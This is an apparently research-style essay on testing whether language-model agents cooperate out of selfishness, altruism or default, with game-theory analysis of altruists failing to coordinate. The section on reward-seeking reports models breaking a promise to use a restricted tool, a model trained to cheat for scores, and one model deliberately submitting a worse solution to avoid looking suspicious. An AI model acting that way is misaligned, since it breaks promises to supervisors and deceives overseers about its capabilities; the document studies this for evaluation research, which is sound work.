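Language models' cooperation rates in the last round vary far more than these averages for people would suggest. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including in ten-round games whose length the models knew. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 56% and 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine, then fell to zero. GPT-5 Nano never got above 2.7%. People in comparable experiments usually cooperate between 10%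 and 20% of the time in the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro clearly has no default of cooperating in every round. The Claude result is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and points out that their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round, but concedes that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. A default of cooperating in every round would also produce the same figures.

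### Remove the benefit

An evaluator can remove the benefits of cooperating in two steps. If cooperating no longer benefits the agent but still helps its partner enough, a selfish agent stops and an altruist continues. If cooperating no longer helps anybody, the altruist also stops, and only an agent that cooperates by default continues.

People respond strongly to changes in incentives. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, cite Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of repeated-game experiments as showing that experienced players generally cooperate much more when cooperation returns more and the future matters more. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, likewise found very low cooperation under very low incentives and very high cooperation under very high ones. With intermediate incentives, letting the players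 move in turn raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points. In theory, the conditions for cooperation are the same whether players move in turn or simultaneously, so what people expect of their partner evidently matters too.

These averages don't show who still cooperates when the incentives are weak. Dreber and colleagues had 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, play a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. One move in eight was switched to the opposite of what the player had chosen. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3 units, the only equilibrium is constant defection. With the larger benefits, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. In nearly all sessions, each player then divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would get nothing else. This task, called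 the dictator game, is a common measure of altruism because the giver has nothing to gain. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

Players cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 3 units and 57% of the time when it was larger. With the small benefit, people who gave in the dictator game cooperated more than those who gave nothing, and a regression estimated the difference at roughly 16 percentage points. With the larger benefits, the estimated difference was about 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. When cooperation could be profitable, people who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect throughout.

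So altruism seems to matter mainly when people have no selfish reason to cooperate, and an evaluator who wants to find altruists should look at those situations. The evidence for this contrast is fairly limited, because only 72 people played with the small benefit. When Dreber and colleagues pooled all the data, the difference between the two conditions became significant only after they controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender.

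Dreber and colleagues also tried to explain the choices with a fixed altruism weight. A weight of 0.22 on the partner's payoff and 1 on one's own (α of about 0.18) fits the games with the small benefit fairly well. With a benefit of 8 units, a player with the same weight would prefer to cooperate always, or to retaliate only after three defections in a row, but few people did either. In the games with larger benefits, 14% to 23% of players defected throughout, even though most cooperative strategies earned considerably more. The researchers attribute this to incomplete learning, so failing to respond to incentives can produce steady defection as well as steady cooperation.

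*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) took the second step, removing the benefit for everybody. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In every round, each player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability *p*. Players get nothing back from the pool, so its only use is to prevent the catastrophe.

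An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. A player who pays this share keeps 20 units if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The two amounts are equal at *p* = 1/2, so on average a group does best by paying nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and exactly 120 units in total when *p* is above 1/2.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In 550 of these games, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100%. Every model except Grok 4.20 paid about an equal share at every positive risk, with hardly any difference between risks below and above 50%. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

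Strong risk aversion could explain paying at low but positive risks, because a catastrophe leaves the players with nothing. It can't explain paying at *p* = 0. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at that level, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B paid between 18 and 21 units each and Grok 4.20 paid 37 of its 40.

At zero risk there is no catastrophe to prevent, so each unit a player contributes to the pool makes that player a unit poorer and nobody else richer. A selfish agent has no reason to contribute. Neither does an altruist, because contributing lowers its objective at every altruism weight below 1. Even a selfless agent, which doesn't mind the loss, gains nothing by contributing. This is why what Huynh and colleagues call a default, meaning contributions that barely change with the risk under a fixed prompt, fits neither the selfish nor the altruistic reading. They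 use the word to describe behaviour, not what goes on inside the model.

Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, so their success rates don't show how differently their players fared. Averaged over all the risk levels, a Gemini player could expect to keep 20 units and a Grok player 5, while the best possible play would have left each with 25.5. Grok 4.20 was the most cooperative of the five models by the behavioural definition and the least by the outcome definition.

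The zero-risk test doesn't show where a default comes from. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may settle on an equal split because it is an obvious choice, or that training after the initial phase may encourage them to pay their share unless told otherwise. Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent weighs its incentives well. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk but its usual share at every other level, so it responded to whether there was any risk but not to how much.

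### Fix the partner's behaviour

When partners can react, an agent may cooperate because it expects them to cooperate in return. Scripted partners remove that reason and let an evaluator calculate what each kind of agent would do.

Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model. In both cases a contribution from the model helps nobody, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing, and so would an altruist that knew the script.

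Partners who always pay 2 make it possible to distinguish selfish from altruistic motives. They put in 100 units between them, so the model's 20 units decide whether the group succeeds. A selfish agent compares keeping 20 for certain with an expected 40(1 − *p*), and pays only if the risk *p* is above 1/2. A full altruist compares the group's totals, 120 if it pays and an expected 140(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and pays only if *p* is above 1/7. At a risk of 30% only the altruist would pay, and at 10% neither would.

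None of the models followed either pattern. With partners who always paid 2, no model's total changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Across all the scripts, the models played the selfish optimum in only 186 games, and in every one of these it was also the equal share. The models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments across three of the scripts, while risk explained at most 5%. A model can therefore keep to a default when risk changes and still adjust somewhat to its partners.

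An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably pay in the early rounds to find out how they respond, so the payments that count most against it are those it makes after the outcome is certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna made almost no such payments. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each paid another 11 or 12 units, on average, after the target had become unreachable. They also kept paying after partners who always paid 4 had guaranteed that the target would be met. Some of these late payments may result from arithmetic errors, because the models had to add up the pool themselves.

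A default can also look like strategy, so defection in the last round is evidence of selfishness only if the agent gains from it. Playing with five partners who always paid 2 units, Qwen3-235B paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. This looks like selfish defection, but the group needed the last payment. At a risk of 90%, paying would have left Qwen3-235B with a certain 20 units, while keeping the 2 units left it with an expected 2.2. In games with copies of itself, it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so the habit depended on the round number.

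This habit had consequences in mixed groups. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games, combining every pair of models in varying proportions. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but with Qwen3-235B in one of the six seats they reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because exact equal shares leave no margin for a missing payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tend to overpay slightly, could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B in one seat. An agent's success with copies of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with others.

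Payoffs within a group don't reward the player the group depends on. Everyone shares the same pool and faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less ends up with more, unless the catastrophe is certain. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tended to copy higher earners, Qwen3-235B came to dominate. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

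Experimenters can also control how much of a partner's past behaviour an agent sees. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven language models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from none to 80. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

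The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same at every length of memory, so incentives alone don't explain the fall in cooperation. An agent that sees 80 rounds of history can still use any strategy that works with two, but it can also hold a grudge for longer. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, so the agents were reacting to the content of the record rather than its length. A selfish agent with a harsh trigger strategy would react this way, but so would a wary reciprocator or a program that continues whatever pattern it is shown, and this test doesn't distinguish between them.

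When agents couldn't see the history of play, cooperation almost disappeared in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it ranged from 3% for Gemma-3-12B to 82% for Mistral-7B. An agent that can't see past rounds can't reciprocate, so the models with high rates were plausibly cooperating by default. But the agents still knew that the game would probably continue, and one that assumed its partner would remember its moves could have been cooperating to do better in later rounds.

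### Restate the goal

An evaluator who controls an agent's instructions can tell it that only its own payoff matters. A selfish agent will then behave as before, while an obedient altruist will stop making sacrifices. An agent that cooperates by default may continue to, or it may stop if it had assumed a cooperative goal only because nobody had given it one.

Huynh and colleagues had reason to suspect such guesswork, because their basic prompt never stated the player's goal. In it, they called the pool a climate account, insisted that the group had to reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints didn't lower any model's contribution, and most of the payments at zero risk remained when the researchers replaced the loaded phrases with neutral ones. Telling the models in the neutral version that the player cared only about its own cash payoff had a larger effect.

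| Average payment per player, out of 40 | Neutral wording, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk, so they could identify a pointless payment once they had a goal to judge it by. But both paid the full equal share at a risk of 10%, although an average player would do better keeping the money. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to move from low payments at low risk to the equal share at high risk. The instruction hardly changed Grok 4.20's payments.

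Restating an agent's goal shows how it follows an instruction, but may not show what it was pursuing before. An agent that becomes selfish when told to might have been an altruist, or might have had no preference about anyone's payoff. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal and never told their models to maximise the group's payoff, so they can't tell whether the models responded to the goal's selfishness or just to being given a goal.

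Once agents have a selfish goal, an evaluator can run the removal tests in reverse by starting with a game that gives them no reason to cooperate and then adding a reason. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. When the models met only once, with no further arrangement, the newer ones nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is what the players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07.

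Contracts between the players raised the average to 0.80, mediators to 0.70 and repeated play with the same partner to 0.59. The average was lowest with reputation, at 0.32 when players could see only their partner's past and 0.23 when they could also see the past of their partner's earlier partners. Since all four arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, most of the gap reflects how well the models used them and how difficult it is to trust varied partners.

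Cooperation that appears when an incentive is added is good evidence that it depends on the incentive. But we should expect this from models instructed to be selfish, so it is little evidence of what they would do without those instructions. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation under repeated play barely changed. A selfish agent would have had no reason to change its behaviour either, because with their payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 0.5. To tell whether the models cooperate by default or because of the incentive, the evaluator would have to test chances below 0.5.

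### Change what the agent believes is wanted

A capable model may also take an instruction in a prompt for a test and do whatever it thinks the tester is looking for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) avoids this by changing a model's beliefs through further training. The paper studies whether models do what their developers want or what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, much as selfish and altruistic agents do in a long repeated game.

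The researchers write documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, in which some false claim is true. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same task. If *f* is one of the two behaviours, the measure is

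grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the developers don't − rate of *f* when the developers want *f* and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Teaching the model a single belief wouldn't be enough to show this. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like that style, or the documents may have brought the style to mind. Setting the grader against another authority in both copies largely cancels the last two effects.

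In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. An evaluator who tested the late version only after it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

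To check the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to flatter a known authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat for higher scores. Its average gap on a matter of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

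The method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The result also holds only for the kind of task tested. The documents may have side effects too. Both copies of the early o3 version broke fewer promises than the model had before the extra training, probably because so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient.

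The fuller account of Højmark and colleagues' work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes using their technique to study other dispositions too, though they did not study cooperation in games. To test cooperation, one copy of an agent could learn that graders reward high joint welfare while users want the agent to win as much as possible for itself, and another copy could learn the reverse. If the agent cooperates to please its grader, the first copy would cooperate and the second would defect. If the agent is altruistic or cooperates by default, both copies would cooperate. Distinguishing altruism from a cooperative default would still require a game in which cooperating helps nobody.

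### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

It would be much simpler to ask agents why they cooperate, or to read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. Dreber and colleagues asked their players. In each situation described, at least 69% rated earning the most points in the long run above doing the morally right thing, and larger majorities rated it above helping the other player. Players who gave more weight to earning points cooperated more, whether the benefits were small or large. In this study, the stated motives fit the behaviour and agree with the results of the dictator game.

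Language models' choices match the incentives less closely. In separate questions during the game, Huynh and colleagues asked their models whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments stayed the same. A very risk-averse player might also answer and act this way, but the results at least show that a model's correct answers about the incentives don't establish that those incentives drive its choice.

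Tewolde and colleagues used a language model to classify the other models' written justifications, and found that the agents justified most decisions at least partly by their own payoff. Every agent had been told to maximise that payoff, so they may have been mostly repeating the prompt. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was better whatever the other players did, but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

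Writing out the reasoning can also change the choice it is meant to explain. In the game where the difference was largest, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, shown 80 rounds of history, cooperated every time when it gave only its decision and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often went through the partner's past defections one by one, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. In such cases the reasoning helps cause the behaviour, but an evaluator can't use it to infer how the agent will act when it answers directly.

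A model's failure to mention its grader is also weak evidence that it isn't seeking reward. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They conclude that what matters is how a model would have acted if it had held different beliefs. Explicit statements can still be useful. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models got the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator can test that stated reason by removing the prospect of a check and seeing whether the model still submits a worse solution.

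## Judging altruists that fail to coordinate

An agent can pass every test of motive and still do badly with an equally kind partner. The two friends who each go to the other's favourite concert have both given way, and may care about each other, but their joint-welfare score is −0.8. Before holding that score against them, an evaluator needs to know how much better any pair could have done in their position.

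### Two friends and two concerts

In the Battle of the Sexes, for a friend with altruism weight α, meeting at their own favourite concert is worth 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α, and meeting at the other's favourite is worth (1 − α) + 2α = 1 + α. Missing each other is worth 0 at every α. Selfish friends (α = 0) value the two meetings at 2 and 1. Full altruists (α = 1/2) value both at 1.5 and don't mind which concert they attend as long as they meet. Selfless friends (α = 1) value them at 1 and 2, so they again disagree about where to meet, because each prefers the other's favourite.

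In the symmetric equilibrium for friends with no convention, each goes to their own favourite with a probability *q* that leaves the other indifferent between the concerts:

(1 − *q*)(2 − α) = *q*(1 + α), so *q* = (2 − α)/3

They meet with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) and share 3 when they do.

| | Selfish (α = 0) | Full altruists (α = 1/2) | Selfless (α = 1) | Both always concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
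| Chance of choosing own favourite | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chance of missing each other | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 1 |
| Expected joint payoff | 4/3 | 3/2 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Joint-welfare score | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Altruism achieves very little here. Full altruism removes the disagreement about where to go, but this only reduces the chance that the two people miss each other from 5/9 to 1/2. They still miss each other because they are in identical positions and must choose independently. If both choose their own favourite with the same probability *q*, their expected joint payoff is 6*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1.5. Full altruists already reach this maximum, so no change of motive would raise their expected joint payoff.

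Always conceding is the worst of the four rules, though it might seem natural for a considerate agent. It isn't an equilibrium at any altruism weight α, because if your friend is going to your favourite concert, going there yourself is worth 2 − α, which is at least 1, while conceding is worth 0.

Unless they follow a fixed rule, two friends will both concede only if they have mistaken beliefs about what the other will do. A friend does best to concede if they think the probability that the other will insist is above (2 − α)/3. This threshold is 2/3 for a selfish friend, 1/2 for a full altruist and 1/3 for a selfless one. Two full altruists who each think the other is 60% likely to insist will both concede and miss each other. A friend can easily form this belief by thinking they are a little more considerate than the other. Two selfish friends with the same belief would both insist and also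 miss each other. A selfish friend who is 70% sure that the other will insist also concedes, so conceding in this game is weak evidence of altruism.

### Two drivers and a bridge

Altruism makes more difference in Chicken. If a driver puts weight α on the other driver's payoff, going alone is worth 6 − 4α to them, yielding alone 2 + 4α, mutual yielding 3 and a crash 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver yields with probability (2 + 4α)/5. This probability reaches 1 at α = 3/4, and above that weight yielding is better whatever the other driver does.

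| | Selfish (α = 0) | Full altruists (α = 1/2) | Selfless (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yielding | 2/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Crash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Both yield | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| One goes, one yields | 48% | 32% | 0% |
| Expected joint payoff | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Joint-welfare score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The best possible total is 8, and neither altruistic pair gets close to it. Mutual yielding is wasteful whenever

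T + S > 2R

where T is the payoff for going alone, S the payoff for yielding alone and R the payoff when both yield. That is true at this bridge but not in the standard version of Chicken, so an evaluator who sees two agents endlessly deferring to each other should check this condition before calling it a failure.

The full altruists score only 0.5, although they crash one-ninth as often as selfish drivers. Most of their losses come from hesitation. The score treats a crash as four times as bad as a hesitation, because a crash falls 8 points short of the best total and a hesitation falls 2 points short. These figures count only the drivers' own payoffs. Suppose bystanders also lose 10 points in each crash, and the drivers ignore this loss. Everyone would drive as before, but the expected total would be 1.2 for the selfish pair and 6 for both the full altruists and the selfless pair. If bystanders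 lose more than 10 points per crash, the selfless drivers do best, although their joint-welfare score is lower than the full altruists'. When one kind of failure is much worse than the others, the verdict should include how often it happens as well as the score.

### Why wanting the best total isn't enough

The same difficulty arises in utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best total consequences. In these games, a utilitarian is a full altruist. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, asks whether a group gets the best result it can if each member does whatever has the best consequences, given what the others do.

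In Regan's main example, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes it is worth 6, and if only one pushes it is worth 0. If both push, neither could have done better by acting differently. The same is true if neither pushes, because pushing alone would have turned 6 into 0. Both agents can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires and still fall 4 units short of the best outcome, which is why Regan calls the theory indeterminate.

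He also proves that a group of utilitarians can always reach the best outcome without anyone departing from the theory. If the group is producing the best results it can, no member could improve them by acting differently, because then better results would have been possible. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the group will reach that outcome.

Regan agrees with the natural response that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but points out that this doesn't follow from the utilitarian principle, which both agents also satisfy if neither pushes. Treating the other agent as equally likely to push or not would lead both to push here, since pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, but this depends on the numbers. If the world were worth 5 when Whiff alone pushed, the same method would lead Whiff to push (7.5 against 3) and Poof not to (5.5 against 5). The result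 would be worth 5, less than if neither pushed.

An argument from symmetry does no better. On this argument, the agents should do the same thing because they are in the same position, and pushing is then the better choice. Regan replies with a second game, worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. These are the values that full altruists place on mutual yielding, a smooth crossing and a crash at the bridge. The best result in this game requires the agents to act differently. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart proposed that each agent in such a case should randomise, with whatever probability would be best if everyone used it. At the bridge that probability is the 4/5 already calculated, which gives an average of 3.2 rather than the best result of 4.

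Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, adds a procedure to the objective. Each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then plays its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. He proves that no theory that only tells each agent what act to choose can guarantee the best result for every group that follows it. If he is right, it is important to know how an agent recognises other cooperators and settles on a plan with them, as well as whether it is a full altruist.

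Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* gives a more realistic example of the problem. Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible, learns that political reform would be immensely valuable but that one more campaigner would hardly affect its chances. He decides to earn money and give it to charity instead. Many of his equally able and well-meaning contemporaries reason the same way, so the campaign never starts, though it might well have succeeded if they had all joined. Each did the best they could given what the others were doing. Hayward concludes that altruists have two basic kinds of reason, one about what each can do alone and the other about what they can do together, and that the two can conflict.

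### When each player supports the other

Game theorists have tried to build mutual support into the idea of equilibrium. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) studies the Berge equilibrium, in which no change by the other players could raise a player's payoff as long as that player keeps to their strategy, so everyone is already doing the most they can for everyone else.

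Colman and colleagues prove that a Berge equilibrium of a two-player game is a Nash equilibrium of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. It therefore describes how selfless agents (α = 1) would play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only Berge equilibrium is mutual cooperation, which makes the idea attractive as an explanation of why people cooperate in games they play only once. At the bridge it is mutual yielding, with a total of 6 out of 8. In the Battle of the Sexes both outcomes where the friends meet are Berge equilibria, so the concept doesn't settle which concert they should choose. Mutual conceding isn't one, because each friend would have been better off if the other hadn't conceded.

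Colman and colleagues illustrate mutual support with the example of a jazz lover married to a lover of classical music. For their anniversary, each buys a recording the other will like, knowing that they will both spend hours listening to it. Both concessions work because the couple can own two records, whereas the friends' concessions fail because they can meet only if their choices match.

Mutual support also fails to select a single outcome in Hi-Lo, a game that looks trivial. Two players get 2 each if they both choose H, 1 each if they both choose L, and 0 if their choices differ. Both matches are Nash equilibria and Berge equilibria. If each player instead maximises the sum of the payoffs, the numbers become 4, 2 and 0, and both matches are still equilibria. Whiff and Poof are playing a version of this game.

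Colman and colleagues think team reasoning can solve this coordination problem. Players ask what *we* want and what their own part in achieving it is, instead of what they want individually and how to get it. Players who reason this way choose H, and Whiff and Poof would both push. But team reasoning doesn't determine what to do when several joint plans are equally good, as they are for the friends choosing a concert and the drivers at the bridge.

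### When altruism creates the problem

Selfish friends and drivers have trouble coordinating too. But *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) uses a simple model to show that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish agents have none. It also shows that, even when coordination isn't a problem, agents who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents. Three small games, with payoffs chosen for illustration, show how this can happen.

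Two students sit an exam that their teacher grades on a curve. If both try hard, one gets an A and the other a B, and each is equally likely to get the A. If only one tries, that student gets the A and the other still gets the B. If both hold back, the rest of the class overtakes them and both get a C. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2. Selfish students try hard whatever the other does, for a total of 7 points. A selfless student wants the other to get the A. If the other tries, holding back raises the other's expected score from 3.5 to 4, but if the other holds back too, it lowers that score from 3 to 2. The selfless pair therefore has to work out who should hold back. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tries with probability 2/3, both get a C one time in nine, and their average total is 6.67.

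The loss can be much larger. In O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, Jim sells his watch to buy combs for Della's hair, while Della sells her hair to buy a chain for his watch. Suppose each gets a payoff of 2 if both keep their treasures, and 0 if both sell. If only one sells, the seller gets 1 and the other gets 5. Two selfish people would each keep their treasure whatever they expected the other to do, and would get 4 in total.

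Two full altruists would like exactly one of them to sell, for a total of 6, but they have no way to know which one should. In the symmetric equilibrium, each keeps their treasure with probability 3/4. Their average total is 4.5, slightly more than the selfish couple's 4, but there is a one-in-sixteen chance that both sell, as Jim and Della did. Each member of a selfless couple keeps their treasure with probability only 1/4, so both sell 9 times out of 16 and their average total is 2.5. In this game, couples with an α above 3/4 do worse on average than selfish ones. Full altruists will also certainly end up with nothing if each is more than 75% sure that the other will keep their treasure, a natural assumption when planning a surprise.

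Partial altruism can do harm even when no one is confused about who does what. For example, a man decides whether to play his stereo loudly, and his neighbour then decides whether to complain to the landlord.

| | Neighbour | Stereo owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet music | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Loud music, no complaint | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Loud music, complaint | 4 | −6 | −2 |

A selfish owner keeps the volume down because a selfish neighbour would complain, and their total payoff is 10. If both have an α of 1/3, the neighbour values putting up with the noise at 4 and complaining at 2/3, so she puts up with it. The owner knows this and values loud music at 5 and quiet music at 4⅔, so he turns it up and the total falls to 9. Two full altruists would get back to 10, because the owner would keep the music down for her sake. With these payoffs, the total falls to 9 when both have an α between 1/13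 and 2/5. The neighbour's altruism removes the threat of a complaint, and the owner isn't altruistic enough to keep the volume down without it. Similarly, an altruist in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can't credibly threaten to defect for ever.

Altruists can also lower welfare in a large population. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a crowd in which some people maximise their own payoff and the rest do whatever would raise the average payoff, given the current mix of choices. They measure the damage with the perversity index:

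perversity index = welfare in the worst equilibrium with altruists ÷ welfare in the best equilibrium when everyone is selfish

A value below 1 means that altruists can make things worse. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 21 each, mutual defection pays 20 each, and a lone defector gets 22 while the cooperator gets 1. If a share *u* of the population cooperates, average welfare is

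W(*u*) = 18*u*² − 17*u* + 20

Welfare is 20 when everyone defects and 21 when everyone cooperates, but it falls in between because a cooperator who meets a defector loses far more than the defector gains. It is lowest, at just under 16, when the share of people cooperating, *u*, is 17/36, or about 47%. At that point, a few more or fewer cooperators make no difference to welfare, so altruists have no reason to change what they are doing. If altruists make up at least 47% of the population, it can therefore be in equilibrium with welfare 20% lower than if everyone had been selfish.

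Hill and colleagues prove that in games with two strategies this can only happen if there are enough altruists and the welfare curve is convex (bends upwards), as this one is. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a curve that bends downwards, so adding altruists never lowers welfare. The 20% is a worst case, and probably a short-lived one. If slightly more people happened to cooperate, each further cooperator would raise welfare, so all the altruists would cooperate. If slightly fewer did, the altruists would all defect and welfare would return to 20.

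### Selecting an equilibrium

The simplest remedy is a shared rule to play whichever equilibrium has the highest total payoff. This works for Whiff and Poof, Hi-Lo and the crowd of altruists, where one outcome is better than the rest. It doesn't help the friends, the drivers or Jim and Della, who face two equally good outcomes and need something other than payoffs to choose between them.

A convention can break the tie by giving the two players different instructions, which a rule of always yielding does not do. The drivers could agree that whoever is going uphill goes first, and the friends could agree that the older one chooses. Hayward calls such ties "Buridanic" cases, after the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay, and argues that a rational agent may settle them by picking whichever option stands out. Even advice chosen by a coin toss will work if everyone knows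 that everyone has heard it.

With a convention, the friends get the full 3 and the drivers the full 8. Neither player gains by departing from the convention, even if both are selfish, so we can infer no more about their motives from success with a convention than from failure without one.

Regan doubts that even talking beforehand is guaranteed to work. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it, and break it if Poof breaks it. As before, utilitarians satisfy their principle whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. An agreement helps only if it changes what each expects of the other, and their shared objective doesn't ensure that it will. This seems right about agents when all we know is their objective. But most people also have a habit of believing what others tell them, and two full altruists have no reason to deceive each other,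 so a little of that habit should be enough.

If both friends speak at once and each politely proposes the other's favourite, they may still fail to agree on a concert. Suppose two full altruists each name a concert at random, go to it if they have named the same one, and otherwise choose at random as before. One exchange of messages cuts their chance of missing each other from 1/2 to 1/4, and allowing up to three exchanges cuts it to 1/16. If only one of them names a concert and the other goes to it, they always meet.

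### Taking turns

Friends who expect to meet often can take turns going to each other's favourites, which gives each of them 1.5 per round. Drivers who alternate at the bridge get 4 each. To settle who goes first, the players can choose at random until they coordinate, then alternate from then on. Full altruists choosing between concerts miss one meeting on average before they coordinate.

People often solve this problem by taking turns. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, report that players in earlier experiments failed to coordinate up to 60% of the time in one-shot versions of the Battle of the Sexes, while more than 80% of pairs took turns in one set of repeated games.

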